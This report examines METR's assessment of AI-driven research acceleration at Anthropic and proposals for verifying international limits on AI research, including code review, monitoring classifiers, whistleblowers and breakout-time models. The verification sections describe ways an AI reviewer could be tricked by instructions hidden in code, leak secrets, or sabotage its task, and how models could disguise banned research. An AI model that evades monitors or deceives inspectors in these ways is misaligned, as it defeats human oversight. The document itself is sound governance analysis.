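### Training compute did not explain it

METR saw Anthropic's figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute, an obvious possible cause, didn't explain the company's faster progress. Even so, training compute may well have kept growing.

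In the formula Ho and colleagues used for capability scores, one part of a model's score grows with training compute and the other reflects the quality of its methods. Suppose a lab's scores rise by 10 points a year, five from compute and five from methods. If the annual rise doubles to 20 points while compute keeps growing at the old rate, compute still contributes five points, so methods must contribute 15, three times as many as before. The even split is illustrative, since METR didn't publish a split. But if the overall rate rises while growth in compute stays constant, the contribution from methods has to rise by a larger factor than the overall rate.

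A monitor who recorded only Anthropic's training compute would therefore have seen no reason for progress to double. The monitor could have correctly certified every training run and still expected much weaker models by October 2026. This is the clearest example so far of a lab gaining capability that its training-compute record doesn't explain, although it comes from one company and the public can't inspect the figures.

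The compute record was still useful, because without it METR couldn't have ruled out the simplest explanation. A broader record might have revealed more. METR looked at Anthropic's spending on AI agents. Agents do much of their work by running models, so their use would appear in Dean and Larsen's ledger as internal inference. An auditor who saw that category rise would know that the company was using more AI labour in its research, but not whether the labour had produced better methods or only more code.

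### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other changes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would have multiplied that by about 1.7. METR calls its attribution substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

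Much of the published evidence for this attribution comes from what employees told METR. They described large gains from using AI, mainly as an assistant, although METR saw some signs that AI systems would soon do more research on their own. In informal Slack polls, staff using the best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

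According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Employees answered with little effort, and one person working 12 times as fast doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast. A researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the chips to run it.

Better surveys are possible. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that an outside group question employees, managers or leaders, giving priority to people who understand exactly what each measure of productivity means over a representative sample. Even careful answers would be estimates of how work would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

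Counts of code are more objective but not much easier to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implied. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he found, standard economic models all give more than a twofold increase in a researcher's output. A simple version of such a model is

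output = code^*s* × other work^(1−*s*),

where *s* is the importance of coding. With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output doubles if *s* is one third and rises 2.8-fold if *s* is one half. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him, and the assumption about quality is doubtful. AI systems can produce a great deal of code that a person would have written more briefly or not at all.

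None of these measures alone would convincingly show that AI had caused most of the acceleration. They are more persuasive together, particularly because METR had excluded faster growth in training compute. But the published evidence doesn't rule out a large contribution from a few good ideas that people had without much help from AI.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had been publishing its own assessments for months, and METR (2026) had already found in a May review that the company hadn't adequately supported the conclusion of its February risk report. Among other problems, METR thought a staff survey that Anthropic relied on had too small a sample and questions that weren't detailed enough. In an updated review, METR objected that Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

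Anthropic's next risk report, in August, acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) notes that the company had become less confident in its assessment because its best task-based tests had begun to saturate. The newest models did so well on these tests that they no longer showed further improvement.

METR could also read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less definite. Brinsa writes that the company's central estimate was just under two, and that it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

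The figures don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's August factor compares its research with what the company could do without AI, whereas METR's doubling compares its progress with an earlier period. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling, its effect is about 1.7-fold, which is still less than two. METR's complaint holds anyway, because the wording of the public report concealed how close the company thought it was.

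The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reading the main investigation, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote, in a comment quoted by thezvi, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration.

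Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying that policy, replied on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to its policy.

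### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR writes in the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept its highest-level conclusions and added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

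Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check. He argued that a full account of what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

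The argument is self-serving but plausible. If a particular training method explains much of the gain, describing it well enough to convince a sceptic may show a competitor what to try. Even a graph of efficiency over time could reveal which kind of training had improved most. But Anthropic could use the same argument to justify removing embarrassing evidence, and readers can't tell how much of what it removed was embarrassing and how much would have helped competitors.

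METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Publishing everything would therefore not have settled the matter. For example, METR investigated bottlenecks, the limits that might slow future progress, and found no evidence that shortages of training compute, experiment compute, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding changed several times as more detailed information came in, and it had little confidence in the result. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

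This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to certify a lab's know-how. The investigators had expert help from a cooperative lab and figures that outsiders don't normally see. After eleven weeks they could estimate, to within a factor of about two, how fast the lab's models were improving, but they were much less sure what was causing the improvement or whether it would continue.

### Where embedded evaluators stand

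A team that stays in a company could follow changes like these as they happen. Amodei proposed permanent outside evaluators in September, and Anthropic committed to having them. The news agency ANI reported that month that Altman had promised OpenAI would match the commitment. In the reply that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish said METR's investigation was separate from Anthropic's commitment and began well before it, though he called the investigation a good illustration of why evaluators are useful. He didn't say whether any embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

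Permanent evaluators could do several things that METR couldn't in eleven weeks. They could watch experiments as they ran instead of reading about them afterwards, compare a forecast with the model that followed, and ask why a project had moved from one row of a compute ledger to another. They would also get to know the staff, which might help them notice evasive answers but could make them more sympathetic to the company.

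More access wouldn't help the public much if the company could still remove the most important evidence. One solution is to show the full findings to someone who doesn't compete with the company. thezvi suggests that Congress should want to see METR's unredacted report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. If legislators kept the report secret and had help interpreting it, they could judge whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions without revealing the methods behind the acceleration.

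## Verifying limits on research through code, records and people

METR had Anthropic's cooperation, but inspectors enforcing an agreement may face a lab that is hiding its best work. Scher considers how governments could verify a ban on some kinds of AI research in that situation, and lists 28 mechanisms that would expose violations or make them less likely.

Scher's test case is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty he wrote with colleagues. It would restrict research as well as chips. He leaves open which research a treaty should ban, but some of his mechanisms would work much better with a simple ban, such as one on all new training, than with a subtle one.

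### Who might break a ban

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret project with tight security and a hidden data centre. An established lab such as OpenAI or DeepSeek generally obeys the law and can't hide its existence, but it could make rapid progress if it broke the rules. A few academics might continue the research out of conviction, with little money.

Eight of the mechanisms help inspectors find secret projects, including whistleblowers, intelligence work, interviews and international search warrants. Twelve apply to labs that have declared themselves and accepted monitoring of their code, records and staff. Five examine what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to stop the spread of algorithms, data and AI systems that can do research.

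Small groups are the hardest to find, since no known method reliably detects eight H100s. Scher expects such groups to progress slowly unless they find an entirely new approach. He also expects that if banned research could lead to prison, investors would leave and most researchers would be deterred. He guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Few people can advance the frontier, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, so inspectors would have a limited number of people to watch as long as humans do most of the research.

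### Reading the code

For declared labs, Scher gives the highest priority to automated code review. An AI system would read the lab's code, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents, and flag anything that looks like banned work. If it found a script that adjusts a model's weights in a way no published method does, inspectors could infer that someone at the lab is working on a new training algorithm. They couldn't tell from the script alone whether the algorithm works well, or how many other ideas the staff haven't coded yet.

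Baker and colleagues suggest making training code easier to check by requiring labs to write it in a standard form. Nearly all training uses some version of gradient descent, which measures how the model's error depends on each weight and then changes the weights to reduce the error:

*g*_i = gradient of *L*(*f*(*X*_i)) at the current weights *W*_i

*W*_{i+1} = *W*_i + *u*(*g*_1, …, *g*_i)

Here *X*_i is a batch of data, *f* is the model, *L* measures its error, and *u* is the rule that turns the gradients into a change in the weights. The lab would submit each part separately, and the verifier would run them in isolation from each other, so the code couldn't simply overwrite the weights with those of a model trained elsewhere. Baker and colleagues would also keep *u* short, perhaps under 10,000 characters, to leave less room for tricks.

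This check is meant to catch code that deceives a verifier, and it helps less in spotting new methods. A better model design is a new *f*, a better update rule is a new *u*, and a better data recipe changes *X*. All three fit the standard form, so the reviewer still has to judge whether each part contains something new.

A lab could also show the reviewer a clean copy of its code and work on another. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds that the lab could move the work to an organisation that has never registered as an AI developer. Inspectors could compare the reviewed code with what ran on the lab's declared chips. This would expose a false copy, but not work done on chips they don't know about.

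Inspectors can also compare written records. Scher suggests that labs keep meeting notes, code changes and workload logs and hand over whatever inspectors request. He also considers making labs register research plans in advance. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make any unregistered experiment a violation, so a lab couldn't excuse one by citing its purpose. The weakness is that researchers and the people who approve their experiments often can't predict where the work will lead.

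### Reviewing training runs for unfamiliar methods

Reviewing the code for large training runs could limit the use of know-how that inspectors never discover. Anyone training a model on a monitored cluster would submit the code, and reviewers would check that every method in it is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI.

Suppose a group with a secret site of 1,000 H100s discovers a way to train with a third of the compute. Inspecting declared chips won't reveal the idea. To train a model that used to take 10^26 FLOP, the group's own chips would need more than two and a half years at 40% of their top speed. A declared cluster of 20,000 H100s could train it in about seven weeks, but the group would have to show its code to the reviewers. If the review works, the group keeps its idea but can't use it on the largest clusters.

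This makes the inspectors' task much more manageable, because they only have to find out whether a particular run contains an unfamiliar method, not everything a lab knows. The review doesn't protect against a group that both discovers and uses its methods on hidden chips, so its value depends on how many of the world's large clusters inspectors monitor.

It also requires a list of methods that are already known. Labs already have secret methods, and a reviewer who has never seen them would flag them as new. A lab could also claim that it had known a forbidden discovery for years. Each lab could deposit hashes of its code on the day an agreement begins, so that it could later prove that a method predates the agreement. Scher mentions a signed ledger of a lab's code that could serve this purpose, though labs would have to include methods they had never properly written down.

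Improvements in data are harder to detect. If a secret group used a better model to write training text for a declared run, the code for that run could look ordinary. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-written data a run may contain, or which models may write it. Reviewers would then need to verify the data, and he thinks the methods Choi and colleagues proposed for this need more research before anyone can rely on them.

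The review works better for a complete halt than for a slowdown. During a halt, any relevant new method is a reason to investigate. During a slowdown, labs would legitimately introduce new methods, and reviewers would have to estimate how much each one had improved the model.

### Monitoring AI systems that do research

If AI systems do most of the research, the evidence will be in the text they read and write rather than in people's notebooks. Scher proposes using classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to check prompts, outputs and tool use for signs of banned research. A conversation in which a model plans a series of training experiments would be good evidence that someone is attempting research.

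Many AI companies already run classifiers on their own traffic to detect misuse. Scher thinks they could fairly easily add AI research to the list of prohibited uses, but that it would be hard to prove to an outsider that the classifiers cover all traffic. Users, or the models themselves, could also disguise AI research as other work. For example, a request to speed up matrix arithmetic might come from a weather forecaster or someone designing a better language model.

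Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so monitoring has to cover nearly all suitable chips before a lack of suspicious text is good evidence of compliance. Scher therefore also considers ways to stop models that can do AI research from being built or spreading. For example, an agreement could limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research. A low score wouldn't prove that the model lacks the ability, for the same reasons that any failed capability test is hard to interpret.

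### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies

Alongside their three hardware layers, Baker and colleagues propose three that depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. These could start much sooner than most of the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that countries could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews in under a year.

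All three rely on secrets being hard to keep among many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of GPT-4's contributors had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^287, or 94%. But eight people wrote the Transformer paper, and for a team of that size the chance would be only 8%. The organisers of a secret team would also choose people they trusted, not a random sample.

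The number of potential witnesses depends on what a lab is hiding. Baker and colleagues list the people who might know:

| Violation | Who might know about it |
|---|---|
| A false account of a declared project | Its researchers and engineers, the executives or officials who ordered the deception, and anyone who helped to fool the monitoring equipment |
| A secret job on declared chips | The same groups, and staff who run the cluster |
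| A hidden data centre | All of these, and builders, maintenance workers, guards, suppliers and finance staff |

Personnel checks are better at exposing a hidden data centre than an algorithmic discovery, because a discovery made in small experiments may be known only to the research team.

A government could prevent staff from contacting inspectors, or watch them so closely that nobody dares to. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement require employees to visit an office the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same time, so a long conversation wouldn't reveal who had reported something. Whistleblowers might also receive money, or asylum for themselves and their families. According to Scher, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Large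 rewards could encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for claims that inspectors can confirm independently.

Interviews can also produce evidence from people who don't want to report anything. Suppose a lab says a team used its compute to study safety, but two members describe quite different projects. Inspectors then have good reason to ask for the records, though they can't conclude that the research was forbidden.

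Employees may not realise that their lab has declared something false, so Baker and colleagues describe a way for them to check. The lab puts the relevant claims, such as how it divided compute between projects, on a computer in a supervised room. An employee reads the claims about their own work and tells the verifier whether they are true. Representatives of both sides watch the employee read but can't see the screen. The verifier takes a hash of the file to make sure that the lab has made the same claims elsewhere. This method catches lies that an honest employee can recognise, but it fails if everyone who knows the truth is willing to lie, or if the lab has divided the work so finely that nobody sees the whole project.

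Intelligence agencies can work without the lab's consent, through informants, intercepted messages or hacking. They could notice a company hiring specialists or renting chips through a front. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But other countries may find such evidence hard to check, and spying can damage the trust an agreement needs.

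Automation weakens the personnel methods because projects need fewer people. Executives, construction workers and data-centre staff would probably remain, but the researchers who understand the new methods might be replaced first. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI systems to refuse illegal work and report it. A lab could remove this training, but somebody would have to do so, and that person could report the lab.

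Scher also suggests resident auditors, who would work inside high-risk labs much as Amodei's embedded evaluators would, but on behalf of the agreement's inspectors. His precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Unlike a reactor, though, AI research can move off-site, because researchers can discuss an idea over dinner and test it on someone else's chips. An auditor who sees nothing suspicious therefore has good evidence about the lab's official work but weaker evidence about any other research.

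### What weapons inspectors could learn about expertise

Arms-control inspectors have usually been much better at verifying materials and facilities than expertise. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. After the government disclosed the programme in 1993, the IAEA examined production records, measured stocks of enriched uranium, visited former weapons sites and questioned staff. It found no sign that weapons components remained.

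In South Africa, inspectors could weigh the uranium and compare it with what the enrichment plants should have produced, but they couldn't make a similar calculation for knowledge. The country had destroyed its weapon designs, but its former designers still remembered a good deal. The IAEA didn't have to prove that this knowledge was gone to conclude that the programme had ended.

In Iraq, inspectors removed weapons-usable nuclear material and supervised the destruction of chemical weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Finding out what scientists knew was harder. In late 2002, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, but many refused to speak unless an Iraqi official was present or they could record the conversation. Inspectors couldn't tell whether a scientist who refused was hiding a weapon or afraid of the government.

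After the American-led invasion in 2003, Mahdi Obeidi, the former head of Iraq's programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges, handed over designs and parts that he had buried in his garden in 1991. Years of inspections had missed them. But investigators also concluded that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme and that its expertise had decayed. Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme, but the interviews had failed to prove it.

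Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have broad access. According to Wasil and colleagues, an inspection of a chemical plant starts with a tour, followed by a detailed plan, a physical inspection and a review of records. Inspectors may also interview staff. The treaty sorts chemicals into three groups by the threat they pose, and inspectors spend more effort on the riskier ones. A member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though none has ever done so.

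These inspections can establish what a plant makes and stores. Chemists may still know how to make a nerve agent, because the treaty limits what people do with that knowledge. An AI agreement could work similarly, but inspectors would have to look for much smaller signs, since the code for a new training method might fit on a phone, whereas a stockpile of chemical weapons fills bunkers.

### When inspection spreads the secret

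Unlike an inspector who counts missiles, one who learns how a lab's new training method works takes home knowledge of the method itself. That inspector may work for a rival government or later join a competing company. Leaks can be punished under a confidentiality agreement, but the inspector will still know the method. A lab therefore has a reason to keep inspectors out even when it has broken no rules.

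Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that improving verification can make agreement harder. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better analysis software makes both problems worse, because it can find violations and secrets in the same data. Even a series of bare compliance reports might reveal how often a lab runs large experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better tools.

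Daley writes mainly about monitoring large training runs, but his argument applies even more strongly to code review and interviews, which deal directly with a lab's methods. He wants every monitoring channel to have "filterability", meaning that it separates the answer about compliance from all other information and lets the inspected side check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that a complete system could achieve filterability against a hostile state. He adds that governments would still have to decide politically how much doubt to accept, as they did over nuclear test inspections in 1963.

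A possible solution is to have an AI system examine the secret material and release only a harmless result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes such a reviewer and estimates that it would take one to four years to develop. A "pass" or "fail" result would contain at most one bit of information, compared with about 1,000 bits for a short sentence describing a method. The system could then be wiped, which isn't possible with a human inspector.

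Both sides would have to trust the reviewer, and nobody yet knows how to make that possible. The lab might hide instructions in its code that trick the reviewer into passing it. The verifier's government might have built the reviewer to leak secrets through its answers. The reviewer might also pursue its own aims, and Scher lists deliberate sabotage by the AI among the risks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a model capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy. A reviewer that can recognise a breakthrough in AI research may also be the kind of system that an agreement tries to prevent.

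People would also have to check the jobs that the automated reviewer flags by mistake. If a lab runs 5,000 permitted jobs a week and the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of them, human inspectors have to examine 50 of those jobs each week. Each time, they may see a secret the automated review was meant to protect.

Zero-knowledge proofs may help with part of this, but *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites known limits on short proofs for computations that consult an outside source, even when privacy isn't needed. Judging whether a method is new and important is also not a simple calculation. A proof might show that an agreed reviewer read the agreed code and returned "pass", but not that the reviewer was right.

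### The civil-liberties objection

Some of these mechanisms would give governments considerable power over researchers who have done nothing wrong. Scher's list includes monitoring software on work computers, secure offices where people can't bring their own phones, government review of papers before publication, lie-detector tests and sting operations. He warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Even well-meaning officials could ban too much, particularly if the law defines forbidden research vaguely.

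Restricting ideas has a legal precedent. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as classified by default, even if it was produced outside government. But a similar rule for AI methods would affect far more people, because those methods are useful in medicine, business and many other fields. Computer scientists also often share code publicly as they work, and they would have to stop doing so in restricted areas.

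The proposals differ in how intrusive they are. Whistleblower programmes pose little danger, since people choose to use them. Scher would fund research into better lie detection, while Baker and colleagues recommend against developing it because governments could abuse it. Baker and colleagues would also limit interviews to questions both sides agreed in advance. This protects staff and trade secrets but may prevent inspectors from following up an unexpected answer.

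Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring people. But people use these systems, and a classifier that looks for banned research has to scan everyone's conversations. Stored conversations can also leak. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* cites a DeepSeek database that held over a million log entries, including chat histories, and that anyone could open without a password.

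Baker and colleagues would limit the intrusion by applying verification only to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. This would exempt most academics and small companies. It would also exempt the small experiments in which researchers discover many new methods. Checking those experiments too would mean monitoring far more people.

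## How much warning time remains when know-how is unverified

If an agreement exempts small experiments, labs may gain know-how that nobody has verified. As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, this may be tolerable if using that know-how to build a forbidden model would take long enough for others to notice and respond.

Breakout time is how long a party that breaks an agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. If that takes one large training run,

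breakout time = required compute / (efficiency gain × chip speed × number of chips).

Required compute is what the run would take with the methods known when the agreement began, and the efficiency gain is the improvement since then. The other parties have enough warning only if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

### From eight years to two weeks

Suppose the forbidden capability takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and a state has 1,000 undeclared H100s, each delivering about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. The run would take 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about eight years. If the state's researchers first improve their methods unseen for three years, it takes far less:

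| Unseen progress for three years | Efficiency gain | Time on 1,000 H100s | Chip-hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 years | 69 million |
| 3-fold a year | 27 | 3.5 months | 2.6 million |
| 6-fold a year | 216 | 2 weeks | 320,000 |

If efficiency triples each year, a state's quickest plan is to work on methods for about two years, rather than wait three, and then train for 11 months. During those two years, the only physical evidence would be small experiments.

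The last column matters for cheating on declared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which inspectors verify as many of a data centre's jobs as they can, and the owner then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. A lab with 20,000 H100s has 175 million chip-hours a year. At first, inspectors could leave a third of them unexplained and still rule out the forbidden run. After three years of 3-fold annual progress, they would have to account for more than 98%. Dean and Larsen hope an audit could achieve an error of six percentage points, which would by then be too large.

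A state could also break out openly, by expelling inspectors from its declared data centres. With 100,000 H100s, it could finish the run in 29 days using today's methods, or in about 26 hours after three years of 3-fold annual progress. Other countries would know at once but would have little time to act.

### What the calculation leaves out

Several simplifications make these breakout times too short. The formula treats 1,000 chips as one very fast chip, but the model has to fit in their memory and the chips have to exchange data quickly. Large runs also fail and restart, especially when the team is out of practice. The state would also need some of its chips for research. Efficiency growth of 3-fold or 6-fold a year comes from a large industry that shares many of its ideas. A secret team would probably progress more slowly, particularly if the agreement also restricted research elsewhere.

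Other simplifications make these estimates too long. An H100 runs faster with less precise arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, assumes about 10^15 operations per second per chip, which would cut the eight years to just over three. The state might also start from a model whose weights are already public, or smuggle in more chips.

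The required compute is a guess, so the example can't be used to forecast when a breakout would happen. But it shows that a verifier who has correctly counted every chip can still be wrong about the warning time by a factor of 27 or more.

### An agreement that gets harder to keep

More chips shorten breakout time, just as better methods do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines this effect for two rival countries that both pause research on AI capabilities but keep building data centres. The later a country cheats, the more compute it has.

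Gan, an economist, models a leader and a follower. Each month, the follower advances by

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The second term is diffusion, the know-how that reaches the follower from the leader. Gan chooses the inputs so that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. With these inputs, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. Catching up takes longer than six months because diffusion shrinks with the gap, so the follower relies increasingly on its own slower research.

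During the pause, the gap between the two countries' models stays the same while each country's compute doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumes development on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. If it starts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. Comparing the two countries' models would not reveal that the catch-up time had shortened.

Gan then asks whether both countries would still choose to cooperate. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that is caught in time gets 1.0, because its rival resumes development too. If inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of catching a cheater within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating doesn't pay if

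*m* ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / *w* ≈ 0.383 / *w*.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Within that limit, monitoring can deter cheating only while *w* is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9, after which monitoring strict enough to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth.

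| Single change to the main example | Cooperation is supportable until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Responding to a discovery takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |

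Each row changes the main example separately, so the gains can't be added together. Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both sides. The 31.8-month figure is the end of the model's range, since by then the planned 36-month pause would finish before a cheater could catch up.

### Why Gan's dates are not forecasts

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Of the inputs Gan varied one at a time, compute growth and monitoring cost changed the date most. The date also depends on a fixed 12-month window for catching a leader that cheats. If that window shrinks as compute grows, the date can come as early as month 12.4.

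The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full pause is overtaken but still reaches the final milestone first, because the follower's own research is much slower. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

The general result is more persuasive than the dates. If chips accumulate during a pause, the same gap between two countries' AI models gives less and less warning. Gan's model assumes that countries that comply learn nothing new about building stronger AI models. If one of them secretly improved its methods in small experiments, it could catch up faster than Gan estimates.

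At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating by making it unprofitable, but a country that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 5% would take about eight times as much monitoring, which is over four times what either country would pay for in the example. Governments that think one successful breakout could be catastrophic would need to meet that 5% standard or find a way to lengthen breakout time.

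### Caps that fall over time

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines several ways of lengthening breakout time. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from inspectors of both countries and could use only methods on an approved list. Post-training of existing models could use no more than 10^23 FLOP, because many models trained above the 10^24 limit are already public and cannot be recalled. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

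If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, a cap of 10^24 FLOP leaves a 100-fold margin. Efficiency growth of 3-fold a year would use up that margin in 4.2 years, and 6-fold growth would use it up in 2.6 years. To keep the margin, the coalition would have to lower the cap each year by the same factor that efficiency grows.

Monitoring would also have to cover smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, a cluster small enough to be exempt, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms became 3 times more efficient each year, after three years the same chips could train an equally good model in under a month. Keeping the original level of protection would then require cutting the exemption from 16 chips to less than one. If that progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring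 those would be feasible or desirable.

The proposed agreement lets a technical body lower compute limits immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the change needs the consent of both the United States and China. Scheduled automatic reductions would avoid a veto, but negotiators would have to choose the rate in advance, and estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. The technical body could test newly approved models to see whether the same compute was producing more capability, then adjust the limits accordingly. These tests would not reveal methods used only at hidden sites.

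### Fewer chips

Halving the number of chips doubles breakout time. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling if its compute stopped growing. The draft agreement therefore allows limits on how many AI chips the world makes each year.

A more drastic option is to destroy the existing chips and dismantle the factories. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to develop superintelligence, but they prefer monitoring because it lets people keep using today's AI. They would gather chips into monitored facilities, where other countries could disable them more easily after an open breakout. They also mention kill switches that either the United States or China could use on the other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

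Switching off a known site is fairly simple because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one place. None of these measures affects chips that nobody has found, and even where enforcement still works, it gets more expensive as dangerous training takes less compute and more groups become capable of it.

### Slower research

Of these remedies, only restricting research slows the growth in efficiency. The draft agreement would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models and on ways to spread training over scattered sites. It would also restrict work on faster or more efficient AI chips, which would otherwise increase the chip speed in the formula.

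Such limits are hard to verify, but they can help even if some people evade them. Suppose restrictions cut efficiency growth from 3-fold to an illustrative 1.3-fold a year. If the run on 1,000 hidden H100s began three years later, it would still take 3.6 years, compared with 3.5 months without restrictions. Inspectors would only have to keep progress slow enough to leave time for detection, not prove that nobody had learned anything.

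Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. One secret discovery of that size would cut the eight-year run to 13 months, without the gradual improvement from which the coalition might have had warning. An approach outside deep learning might need so little compute that limiting chips would offer no protection.

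### Agreed responses to suspicion

Detecting a breach early helps only if governments can respond in time. Under the draft agreement, a country accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the coalition's executive council then orders an inspection, the country has 24 hours to admit inspectors. The explanation and the wait for access could take up six days of a two-week breakout, not counting the council's deliberations.

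The council may never order the inspection, because it acts only by consensus and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each could still gather intelligence on the other. A country with credible evidence could then impose sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb the suspected facility. The other parties would promise not to retaliate if the action was necessary and proportionate.

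In Gan's model, a country responds to cheating by resuming its own development. That threat deters cheating only if the country would rather race than wait. When Gan replaces the game's milder risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather wait than race during the first six months, so its threat wouldn't work. Disabling the cheater's chips avoids this problem but could start a war over a false alarm. That risk is greater when breakout time is short, because governments have less time to check the evidence.

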